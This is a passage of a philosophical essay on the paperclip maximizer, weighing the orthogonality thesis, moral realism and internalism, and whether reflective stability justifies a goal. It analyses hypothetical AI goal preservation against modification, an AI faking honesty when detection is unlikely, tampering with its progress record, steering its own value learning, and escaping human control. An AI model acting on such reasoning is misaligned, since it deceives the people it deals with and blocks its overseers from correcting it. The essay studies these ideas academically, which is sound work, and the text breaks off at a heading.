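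Pluralism still has a drawback. A pluralist can agree that someone who keeps the money and leaves a stranger to die has acted immorally. But if that person asks whether they were wrong to put themselves first, the pluralist can only name standards by which they were and others by which they weren't. Baker points out that every theory has to allow some arbitrary choices, since reasons can be evenly balanced. That is true, but people who feel torn between a stranger's life and some money don't usually think their reasons are evenly balanced.

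The argument from deliberation has limited force for the maximizer, because the maximizer never feels torn. Howard and Laskowski describe a virtuous person who wants each good thing as much as it deserves. She can decide to stay and help by working out how to get what she most wants, without thinking about what she ought to do. The maximizer reasons the same way from its single desire, so it doesn't need a final ought either. Even if people need one to resolve their own conflicts, it doesn't follow that there is anything the maximizer ought simpliciter to do.

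## Whether a fully informed agent would give up an arbitrary goal

Philosophers who disagree about what the paperclip maximizer ought to do can still ask whether it would keep its goal if it knew more. People often lose interest in a goal once they understand it better. A student who has always wanted to be a surgeon may find after a week in a hospital that she wants something else. Perhaps a maximizer that understood everything would see that a trillion unused paperclips aren't worth a town. If so, there couldn't be an agent like the one in the argument from coherence, which makes no factual mistake and still wants only paperclips.

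### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The best-known reason for thinking that such an agent could exist is the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's formulation, "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". According to the thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

A few goals are incompatible with some levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, but he admits that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that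 the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked what it wanted, but neither exclusion applies to wanting paperclips.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so he takes no stand on whether bizarre goals are irrational. He accepts that a very intelligent agent might lack some sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality requires. An objectivist can therefore accept his whole thesis. It would be true even if every possible maximizer were badly mistaken about what is worth doing, so it doesn't imply that the agent has any reason to pursue its goal.

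One could object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, which would answer the objection, but Bostrom doesn't want to rely on Hume. He describes three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- The agent might have a standing desire, such as a desire for paperclips, strong enough to override whatever those beliefs moved it to do.
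- An agent might become as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring beliefs of that kind.
- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires, and to make it pursue any goal at all.

He also allows that there may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but a brilliant planner could still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

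Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. On the weak form, an agent could exist that makes paperclips for their own sake, since a mind can work out how to make them. On the strong form, this agent also needn't be twisted, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself, and would have no difficulties beyond those of the task. A hopeless task, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, is just as hopeless for someone who attempts it for money.

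The strong form would be false if an agent could want paperclips for their own sake only by being unable to notice how pointless they are, and if this inability limited its intelligence. The people whom aliens pay to make paperclips would not have this limitation, so they could become far better at making paperclips than any maximizer.

The weak form is hard to deny. Armstrong points out that anyone who rejects his version of the thesis must say that for some goal, no efficient agent with that goal could exist. A human society that badly wanted to build one would then have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. But the argument from coherence needs the strong form, because the weak form allows agents with a blind spot about their own goal, and such agents might not be fully informed.

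Neither form of the thesis specifies how often intelligent agents will have strange goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a 2025 paper on AI risk, describes the thesis as the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, including the objective moral good. Someone could accept this and still think that most very intelligent agents would be decent.

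### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that defenders of the orthogonality thesis (that any level of intelligence can go with any goal) often change what they mean by "intelligence". They criticize an argument that AI could destroy humanity, which combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think each premise is true in some sense of "intelligence", but that no single sense makes both true.

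To escape human control, an AI would need *general* intelligence of the kind people have, but much more of it. The second premise is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach whatever goal an agent has. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. An agent that far exceeded people in nearly every respect should be able to do this too.

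Müller and Cannon explain the difference by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In typical stories about AI risk, such a system works out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. They find no principled reason why a system that can think so far beyond the board would never also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts them and should therefore be avoided.

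In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, because he can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He also thinks there is a principled line between two senses in which a thought can be accessible to an agent. The agent may be able to consider whether the thought is true or, in the stronger sense, to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't conclude that it is, because more intelligence makes that false conclusion less accessible.

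He applies this to one of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list, that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and an intelligent program will reject it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, or more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program can work out that the thought is true. But its goal is to win at Go, so it has no motive to act on this.

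This reply handles thoughts about utility better than it handles the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. Someone who says this means that other things really are more important, and isn't talking about the program's goal or the Ten Commandments. If it is a fact that other things are more important, Häggström's translations leave it out, as he recognises when he discusses moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.

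The examples of the general and the chess player also support Müller and Cannon less than they seem to. The chess player lets the child win out of existing concern for the child, and the general gives up a battle because she already wants to win the war. Taking a wider view reminds each of them of something they already valued. When the maximizer considers the whole steel industry instead of one furnace, it is likewise reminded of a larger goal it already had, which is to make paperclips.

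### Whether general learning brings moral learning with it

Perhaps no agent could acquire general intelligence without also coming to care about others. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, explores the idea of a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethically relevant features of a situation. If there is one, an engineer couldn't leave out or remove ethics without damaging the rest of the mind.

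Some of Railton's evidence comes from research on psychopathy. Unlike the cool, calculating psychopaths in films, those in the studies he cites showed serious deficits in attention and impulse control. They were also bad at foreseeing harmful outcomes, even for themselves. Railton thinks this helps explain why psychopaths have trouble keeping to long-term plans.

More evidence comes from child development. Infants depend on adults, so they must learn to predict what adults will do. They may at first use their own minds as a guide, but they predict better once they represent other people's motives and beliefs as different from their own. Railton compares this to learning a map that isn't centred on oneself. By the age of three or four, children question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm.

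The maximizer would need an excellent map of this kind, at least to predict how the townspeople will respond to the bulldozers. But it could know that a woman wants to keep her house without giving her wish any weight, just as a successful con artist understands people well and uses that understanding against them. Railton himself says that an artificial system could do what empathy does for people if it both modelled others' states skilfully and gave their goals intrinsic weight in its decisions.

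Railton accepts that manipulative individuals can be intelligent and do well for a long time, but he replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is easier than building one. In experiments where players decide how far to trust each other, manipulative people tend to choose the narrowly self-interested strategy, but no known human community mostly plays that way. Self-driving cars would also learn faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own data to gain an advantage.

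That is a good argument against selfishness, but the maximizer isn't selfish. A million copies of it could share data with complete trust because they would all want the same paperclips. If they still needed human scientists, they would have a reason to keep the scientists cooperative for as long as the need lasted.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) answers all of these arguments by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence might not care about morality, even if it gave the best answers to every ethical question and wrote the best papers in moral philosophy. It doesn't imply that intelligence and moral reasoning are independent. To refute the thesis, Dung thinks, a critic would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals.

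*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, comes closer to attempting this. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that a sharp separation between intelligence and values is unrealistic. But it ties intelligence to survival and growth, which wolves and viruses also pursue. An agent whose values came from that source might still harm the town, even if it didn't care about paperclips.

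Machine learning provides some evidence on the other side. Many AI systems learn by earning a numerical reward, and Dung observes that programmers can choose almost any reward and still get a system that is very good at earning it. Some systems trained on video games have learned to score points by moving in circles indefinitely. So, at least in systems like these, skill doesn't depend on having a sensible goal. But Dung leaves open whether training with an equally wide range of rewards could produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

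People also appeal to the characters of brilliant individuals. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Dung cites, points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, Werner Heisenberg being a striking exception. Armstrong mentions the humanitarian Darwin, but also the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. We can learn little about the maximizer from such lists, because everyone on them had human emotions and a human upbringing.

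There is also some reason to distrust the feeling that a highly intelligent agent would surely give up the goal of making paperclips. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people infer moral competence, and even moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence. The inference may be right, but people seem to make it readily, whether or not they have an argument for it.

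### What counts as a paperclip

Learning more might change a goal even if there are no moral truths to learn, because the agent might discover that its goal was unclear. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether "paperclips" covers staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap at the first use, or clips in a computer simulation. Petersen also asks whether clips just like the ones on our desks count if nobody could ever use them, because the agent has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. If a paperclip must have a real chance of being useful, a paperclip maximizer is much less dangerous.

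No programmer could answer all these questions in advance, so the agent would have to learn what its goal is. Petersen thinks this leads to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If the agent revises its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary, and the agent hasn't learned anything.

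Petersen's answer comes from *specificationism*, the view that practical reasoning includes making vague ends more definite. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value warm company over money. Even if we describe him as finding a better means to the happiness he always wanted, "happiness" is so vague that working out how to get it is hard to separate from working out what it is. On this view, Scrooge is guided by how well his aims, beliefs and possible plans fit together overall. That standard is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

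He then tries to derive ethics from coherence. An agent that is still learning its goal has to make it fit with what its later versions will pursue. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there would be no sharp line between the agent's future self and a separate descendant with the same aims. Petersen thinks the agent would see its designers in the same way, as earlier parts of one "teleological thread". What they wanted would then help determine its own goal, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals would in turn merge into other people's. An agent that tried to reconcile everyone's goals in forming its own would be reasoning much as an ethical person does. Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical in this way.

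The weakest step is probably the one from later versions back to the designers. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 paper on goal retention, notes that humans understand the goals their genes gave them and deliberately subvert them. For example, someone who uses contraception may know that evolution favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but she doesn't conclude that she must really want children. A maximizer could understand its designers' intentions equally well and be just as unmoved by them.

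Some AI systems seem to interpret instructions sensibly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper from June 2026, reports that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. This is evidence that a company that asked such a model for more paperclips wouldn't accidentally get a maximizer. It is weaker evidence about a system that already wants paperclips for their own sake and isn't trying to follow instructions.

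Petersen's argument also has less force against the agent in the argument from coherence, whose preferences are complete by stipulation. That agent has already ranked a world with an extra 20-nanometre clip against one without it, so it has no open questions about what counts as a paperclip. Petersen allows that his argument would offer no protection if someone could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size in advance, and that simple goal were enough for a superintelligence. The argument does suggest that agents with vague goals might become quite different as they learned, and most goals that people state in words are vague.

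An agent may also come to believe that its goal depends on something that doesn't exist. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* discusses a hypothetical AI whose programmers tell it to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. If the AI comes to think that there are no souls, nothing it could do would count as success, and it isn't clear what it should do next. A goal about paperclips is less likely to fail in this way. But even if physics somehow showed that there were no paperclips, only atoms in various arrangements, the agent wouldn't learn from this what to care about instead.

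### From moral truths to a new goal

The most direct argument that knowledge would change the maximizer's goal starts from moral realism. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, sets it out in steps:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Being more intelligent tends to cause an agent to have more true beliefs.
3. So it tends to cause an agent to have more true moral beliefs.
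4. Believing that something is morally wrong is a very good reason not to do it, and a strong motive.
5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit the moral truth.

The argument is about what is likely, and the essay says that it doesn't challenge the weak form of the thesis. A maximizer could be like a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution. We can describe such a person, but we wouldn't expect to meet many.

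Häggström describes what would have to be true for knowledge to force the change:

- there are objective moral truths,
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and
- any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute every part of it. He is sceptical of it but acknowledges that if it is true, most of his own defence of the thesis fails.

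The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if an agent did this, maximizing paperclips had never been its final goal, and it must have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. He later noticed that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can keep maximizing paperclips as its final goal however much it learns, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

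Even if moral truths exist, the maximizer might not discover them. Sekatskaya thinks that if they are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance", though no certainty, that humans and AI would come to agree about them. The comparison with mathematics is attractive because an agent that can build a steel industry must know a lot of mathematics, and facts about prime numbers aren't discovered by physical observation.

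But the maximizer has an incentive to correct mathematical errors that it lacks for moral ones. Errors in its calculus can make its furnaces fail, so that it makes fewer paperclips. But it can accurately predict how furnaces, steel and frightened people will behave while falsely believing that pain doesn't matter. That belief needn't contradict its other beliefs either. As the discussion of Street's lottery showed, a maximizer that began with strong confidence in the value of paperclips could remain confident. Anyone who thinks it would find the moral truth must think that intelligence includes some capacity to recognise value directly, which goes well beyond prediction and planning.

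The moral truth might also be bad for the townspeople. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that if only the total amount of pleasure mattered, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to rearrange as much matter as possible into whatever form produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human bodies are unlikely to be that form, so an agent that gave up paperclips to maximize pleasure would still have reason to rearrange the matter in the town, including its people.

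Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures an agent's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the agent learns. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. Between these extremes, there might be several places where it could settle, perhaps depending on where it started. Learning might then rule out paperclips as a final goal without leading every agent to the same goal.

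### What makes a moral judgment sincere

The argument seems to me weakest in its remaining condition, that knowing the moral truth moves an agent to act on it. The usual support for this condition is moral internalism. A strong version holds that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. Externalists think a person could sincerely judge that an act is wrong without having any motivation to avoid it.

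In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited by Dung, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. These figures measure opinion among philosophers, not the probability that either view is true.

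Many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the maximizer needn't be either. Internalists also commonly accept that other motives can outweigh moral ones. Someone may sincerely think that she ought to visit her aunt, feel some inclination to go, and still stay at home. Similarly, a maximizer that felt a slight inclination to spare the town could still build its factory, as in the first of Bostrom's three possibilities.

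Dung argues that even if the strong version is true and moral motives always win, this wouldn't force the maximizer to change. Dung's reason is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what happens to an agent that studies ethics.

Suppose we call people fans of a team only if its victories please them. Then it is necessarily true that every fan is pleased when the team wins. It doesn't follow that someone who learns the team's whole history will start to enjoy its victories. If they don't, we won't call them a fan, however much they know.

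Philosophers have long discussed a similar figure in ethics, the *amoralist*, who fully understands moral arguments but is unmoved by them. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they do deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, or lacks some concept that other people have.

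Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this case and implies only that the superintelligence wasn't making a sincere moral judgment when it spoke.

Yudkowsky considers a more ambitious view, that what is right must by definition motivate anyone who understands it. Defenders of this view can say that the maximizer doesn't "truly understand" rightness, even if it predicts everything people will ever say or think about right and wrong. But if this lack of understanding never leads to a bad prediction or plan, pointing it out doesn't change how the maximizer behaves.

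I think Dung's reply succeeds against anyone who hopes that internalism will protect the town. Learning about people's suffering might still cause some agents to care about them, as it does with many humans. But that would depend on the agent's psychology, and the definition of a moral judgment can't determine how the maximizer works.

### Which facts a fully informed agent knows

The internalist could, however, reply that the maximizer isn't fully informed. If destroying the town is wrong and the maximizer can't sincerely judge that it is, then there is a truth the maximizer fails to grasp. Whether this reply is fair depends on what "fully informed" covers.

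Suppose the maximizer knows how many people its factory will hurt, how badly and for how long. An objectivist will say it is still missing the fact that this pain counts against building the factory. Street would say there is no such fact about the maximizer, because the pain conflicts with nothing it values.

If full information includes the facts about reasons, objectivists expect a fully informed maximizer to learn that its goal is worthless, and subjectivists expect it to learn that its goal gives it reasons. We can't decide between these views by asking what the maximizer would believe, because we would first have to know what the facts about reasons are.

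The argument from coherence concerns only simple facts, about such things as steel, pain and what people will do. Nothing seems to prevent an agent who knows all such facts from wanting only paperclips. Objectivists can agree that the maximizer would keep its goal and still think the goal mistaken, because they never thought that knowing these facts was enough to show anyone what is worth doing.

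An externalist who believes in objective reasons must also consider an agent that knows even the facts about reasons. This agent judges that it has most reason to spare the town, but it builds the factory anyway. Kolodny would call it irrational because it acts against its own view of what it has conclusive reason to do. Yet its intentions, beliefs about means and preferences could still be fully consistent with one another. It could therefore be instrumentally coherent, and informed in the widest sense, while knowing that it has most reason to stop.

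## Whether stability under reflection justifies a goal

An agent that knows every ordinary fact also knows how its own mind works, and a computer program that knows this may be able to rewrite its final goal. Suppose the maximizer can do this but, after considering the alternatives carefully, decides to keep wanting paperclips. People usually think better of a commitment that has survived such a review than of one that nobody has questioned, so perhaps the maximizer's decision to keep its goal would justify it.

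### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky explains why such an agent would keep its goal with a story about Gandhi in *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because when he decides, he still thinks it would be terrible for more people to die. He will refuse even though the killings wouldn't trouble him once he had taken the pill.

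The general rule is that an agent judges a change to its goal by the expected value of the results under its present goal. If $U_i$ measures success by its present goal $i$, the agent adopts a new goal $j$ only if

$$E[U_i \mid \text{adopt } j] > E[U_i \mid \text{keep } i].$$

Both sides use $U_i$. How well the agent would do by its new goal doesn't enter into the comparison.

Suppose that an agent's choice of goal would have these results:

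| Goal the agent pursues from now on | Expected paperclips | Expected units of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 100 | 2 |
| Welfare | 5 | 80 |

The maximizer compares only the paperclip totals. Keeping its goal yields 100 and adopting concern for welfare yields 5, so it keeps its goal. An agent that cares about welfare makes the same comparison using the last column and also keeps its goal.

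A goal is *reflectively stable* if an agent that holds it would choose to keep it when able to change it. The agent might still fail to keep it. Arbital notes that a less capable agent might not understand which changes to its code would preserve its preferences. Such an agent would want a safe way to improve itself but might not have one.

Even adding to a goal can count as a loss. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists when someone tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

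### Which goal does the judging

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that, for this reason, any intelligent system would have a basic drive to preserve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for situations where it fails. They conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of doing so and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future.

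An agent that scored each future by whatever goal it would have in that future could give itself the goal that there be at least one paperclip, see that one already exists, and count the rest of history as a complete success.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss a similar agent, which has an internal record of its progress and finds it easier to tamper with the record than to make progress. They think the agent's goal was always a high number in the record, and that its designers were mistaken about this.

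Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that coherence requires an agent to judge the future by its present goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for reasons), and argue that means-rationality never forbids an agent to abandon a goal. Their reason is that an agent that abandons a goal hasn't failed to achieve it while it still has the goal, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal. They accept that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

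A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose her goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and decides not to press it. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides this, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing to do something she knows is necessary for it.

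The critic seems right if Marian still intends to have a blue wall when she decides, because she is then instrumentally incoherent. But if she gives up that end at the same moment, she meets the wide-scope requirement in the other permitted way.

It is harder for the maximizer to give up its goal coherently, because it not only intends to make paperclips but also ranks a future with 100 of them above a future with 5, whether or not it will still care about them by then. If it chose the future with 5, it would go against its own ranking at the moment of choice. It could lose its goal without being incoherent, for example if a stray particle damaged its memory, but it couldn't coherently choose to give the goal up in exchange for nothing.

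The source of the maximizer's stability casts some doubt on the idea that stability justifies anything. The maximizer is stable because it prefers more paperclips, is coherent and knows its own code. If those facts didn't give it a reason to make paperclips, it is hard to see how the resulting stability could.

### Changing a goal for the sake of the goal

Under the same rule, the maximizer sometimes changes its final goals. Suppose a steel supplier will trade only with an agent that values honesty for its own sake. Adopting honesty as another final goal would sometimes lose the maximizer paperclips, but the trade would more than make up for this and raise the expected total to 120. Since 120 is more than 100, the maximizer adopts the goal.

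A promise might not be enough to get the steel. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI would only lose by giving her the reward, and Alice can foresee this. Concern for its reputation might keep the AI honest for a while. But an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, because it can later regain people's trust by visibly changing its goals.

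The maximizer would still prefer to deceive the supplier if it could. Suppose a successful pretence would yield 125 paperclips, because the maximizer could cheat later, and a failed one would leave it with the original 100. If $d$ is the chance of detection, pretending yields $125 - 25d$ on average, which is more than 120 whenever $d$ is below one in five. The maximizer therefore becomes honest only if the supplier is good enough at telling real honesty from fake. This is why Miller and colleagues require, for most such changes, that other agents can at least partly observe what the agent wants.

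Bostrom, who calls the tendency to preserve one's final goals "goal-content integrity", lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change them:

- Others can see the agent's goals and draw conclusions from them, as the steel supplier does.
- Others have preferences about what its goals should be, and it has reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves.
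- Part of its goal is expensive to store and so unlikely to matter that deleting it is worthwhile.

Miller and colleagues construct many examples of the social kind. An agent that must agree with someone on how to split 100 dollars could make itself hate getting less than 80. The other party would probably give in, but if both did this, they would get nothing. A paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies could make itself loathe green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these count as much as any others toward its original goal.

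Honesty isn't always worth adopting. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they aren't sure. An agent that couldn't lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so attackers would infer from its silence that the castle was weak. If the agent would lose 100 paperclips if the castle were destroyed and 10 in a raid, an honest agent would lose 50 on average, while an agent whom nobody believes would lose only 10.

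These changes can also turn out badly by the standard of the original goal, even if the agent approves each one when it makes it. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and seal it by each giving equal weight to both products. Suppose the paperclip maximizer expects the alliance to produce 130 of each, which beats the 100 paperclips it could have made alone. The allies then unexpectedly meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. War would leave 40 of each product, for an average of 40. Giving in would leave no paperclips but 300 thumbtacks, for an average of 150. The former paperclip maximizer should give in by its new goal, and so it ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by binding itself, when it made the first change, to refuse any later change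 that would be a loss by its original goal.

In an even starker case from Häggström, a more powerful AI that cares about preserving ecosystems captures the maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer adopts the new goal. Häggström adds that the threat works under the two classical theories of rational decision but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail.

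A maximizer far more powerful than everyone else would have little use for these bargains, and Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis holds fully for it. At the other extreme, they imagine competition so fierce that falling slightly behind is fatal, and they expect every survivor to have given up nearly all of its original goal. A goal's stability therefore depends partly on which other agents its holder faces.

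### The argument that stability justifies

The best argument for treating stability as a justification is that an agent has no better one available. The maximizer knows all the ordinary facts, including where its goal came from and what pursuing it will do to the town. It has compared the goal with the alternatives and endorses it. Anyone who says the goal is still unjustified has to say what standard they are using. Häggström points out that nobody can compare two goals without a criterion, and that the maximizer has only its present goal to use as one. It can't start from nothing either. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent with no motivations would have no motive to do anything, including learning what to value.

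The view that stability under reflection justifies a goal has some merit. A vegetarian might read the arguments against her view, visit farms, listen to her critics, and remain convinced. If we tell her that her commitment is still unjustified, she can fairly ask what else she was supposed to do. She might also object that our standard isn't hers if no amount of reflection would lead her to accept it.

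The main difficulty is that almost every goal passes the test. In the table, each agent does best by its own goal if it keeps that goal. This will usually hold however many rows and columns we add, because agents that pursue something tend to produce more of it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving even randomly chosen desires.

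Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, contrasts goals with ordinary defects. If an AI has trouble with general relativity or plays poker badly, we can expect it to fix this as it improves itself, whatever its goals, but we can't expect the same of a preference for paperclips over human flourishing, because the AI doesn't regard that preference as a defect. The few goals that are unstable under reflection are mostly odd ones, such as the goal of having some other goal.

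The symmetry objection is that if the goals of making paperclips, counting sand and preventing murder are all stable under reflection, then stability can't show that one is better than another. Similarly, measuring a ruler against itself can't show whether it is accurate, because every ruler matches itself.

A subjectivist can reply that stability justifies a goal only for the agent who holds it, so it can justify paperclips for the maximizer and preventing murder for Gandhi without favouring either goal. The objection refutes the claim that the maximizer's endorsement shows paperclips to be worth having, but not the weaker claim that each agent's endorsement gives that agent reasons.

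The steel supplier case is also a problem for the modest idea. Before the supplier turns up, the maximizer would choose to keep its goal. Afterwards it would choose to change the goal, so the goal is no longer stable. If the maximizer had reason to make paperclips because its goal was stable, it would lose that reason when the supplier arrived. But it would accept the supplier's terms only to get 20 more paperclips. If it has reason to accept the terms, it must still have reason to want paperclips, and that reason can't depend on its goal being stable.

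One could avoid this result by testing only whether an agent would keep its goal if nobody rewarded or punished it for having that goal. This restriction seems sensible, since the captor's threat is not evidence that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. But the maximizer adopted the ecosystem goal by the same calculation that leads it, at other times, to keep its paperclip goal. If that calculation is not evidence about the merits of ecosystems, it is hard to see why it should be evidence about the merits of paperclips.

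### Computed endorsement and open reflection

Philosophers who think that reflection can justify a goal usually mean reflection that also draws on a person's other concerns. A lawyer who wonders whether to keep trying to become a judge can think about how little she sees her children, how bored she is by most of her cases and what she admires in a friend who left the profession, as well as which choice would make her more likely to become a judge. Her ambition somewhat influences her thinking, but she could still decide to give it up.

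The maximizer's review can't lead it to give up its goal unless doing so would produce more paperclips. It could read all of moral philosophy, but it would judge each argument by how accepting it would affect paperclip production. Its endorsement therefore means only that wanting paperclips is a good way to get them. Korsgaard, whose account of reasons centers on reflective endorsement, could reasonably deny that this calculation is reflection.

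Armstrong shows that an agent that is still learning its values can also protect the ones it already has. Suppose an AI learns what to value partly by asking people questions. If its current values already guide its choices, it may avoid a question whose answer would change them, or phrase it in a way it expects to produce a different answer. Armstrong calls this "motivated value selection". People do this too, as when a man who suspects that a documentary about slaughterhouses would put him off meat decides to watch something else.

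Human reflection may always be circular. The lawyer judges her ambition by her love for her children and her admiration for her friend. She can question either of these in turn, but only by relying on some of her other values. If she questioned all her values at once, she would have nothing to judge them by. People who began with very different values might each reflect carefully in this way and become more convinced of their own.

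Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion. On this view, we don't know clearly what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try things out until something suits us, and other people easily influence us along the way. The maximizer has a clear final goal, so it doesn't need to search for one. He says one of the closest human approximations to its dedication is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to buy his next dose.

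Some of what people call reflection is probably confusion of this kind. But the addict example also suggests why having several concerns is valuable. An addict who loves his mother can object to the robbery because of that love, and if he later gives up the drug for her sake, that doesn't mean he was confused before about what he wanted.

In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig rejects the assumption that a rational agent can't change its final goal. He argues that an artificial agent with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal as it developed. He compares this with autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to "give oneself the law", which an agent with an immutable goal would lack. If he is right, the maximizer's calculation is only one way for an intelligent agent to treat its goal. The maximizer would still keep its goal, but more because of how it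 works than because intelligence or rationality requires it.

Human reflection seems less circular than the maximizer's, though it is still partly circular. When the lawyer's ambition survives reflection, she has judged it by her other values, and it could have failed. This gives her some reason to trust the ambition if those other values deserve trust, but it doesn't independently prove that they do. The maximizer has no other values, so it can't get even this limited support for wanting paperclips.

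One might instead ask whether people, rather than the agent itself, would endorse its goal on reflection. Commenting on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests building systems that defer to human judgments, including hypothetical ones, so that the systems would adopt whatever values people would endorse on reflection. Such a system could be open to correction in a way that the maximizer isn't. Whether its values were justified would then depend on whether human reflection justifies anything.

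### What each view can make of stability

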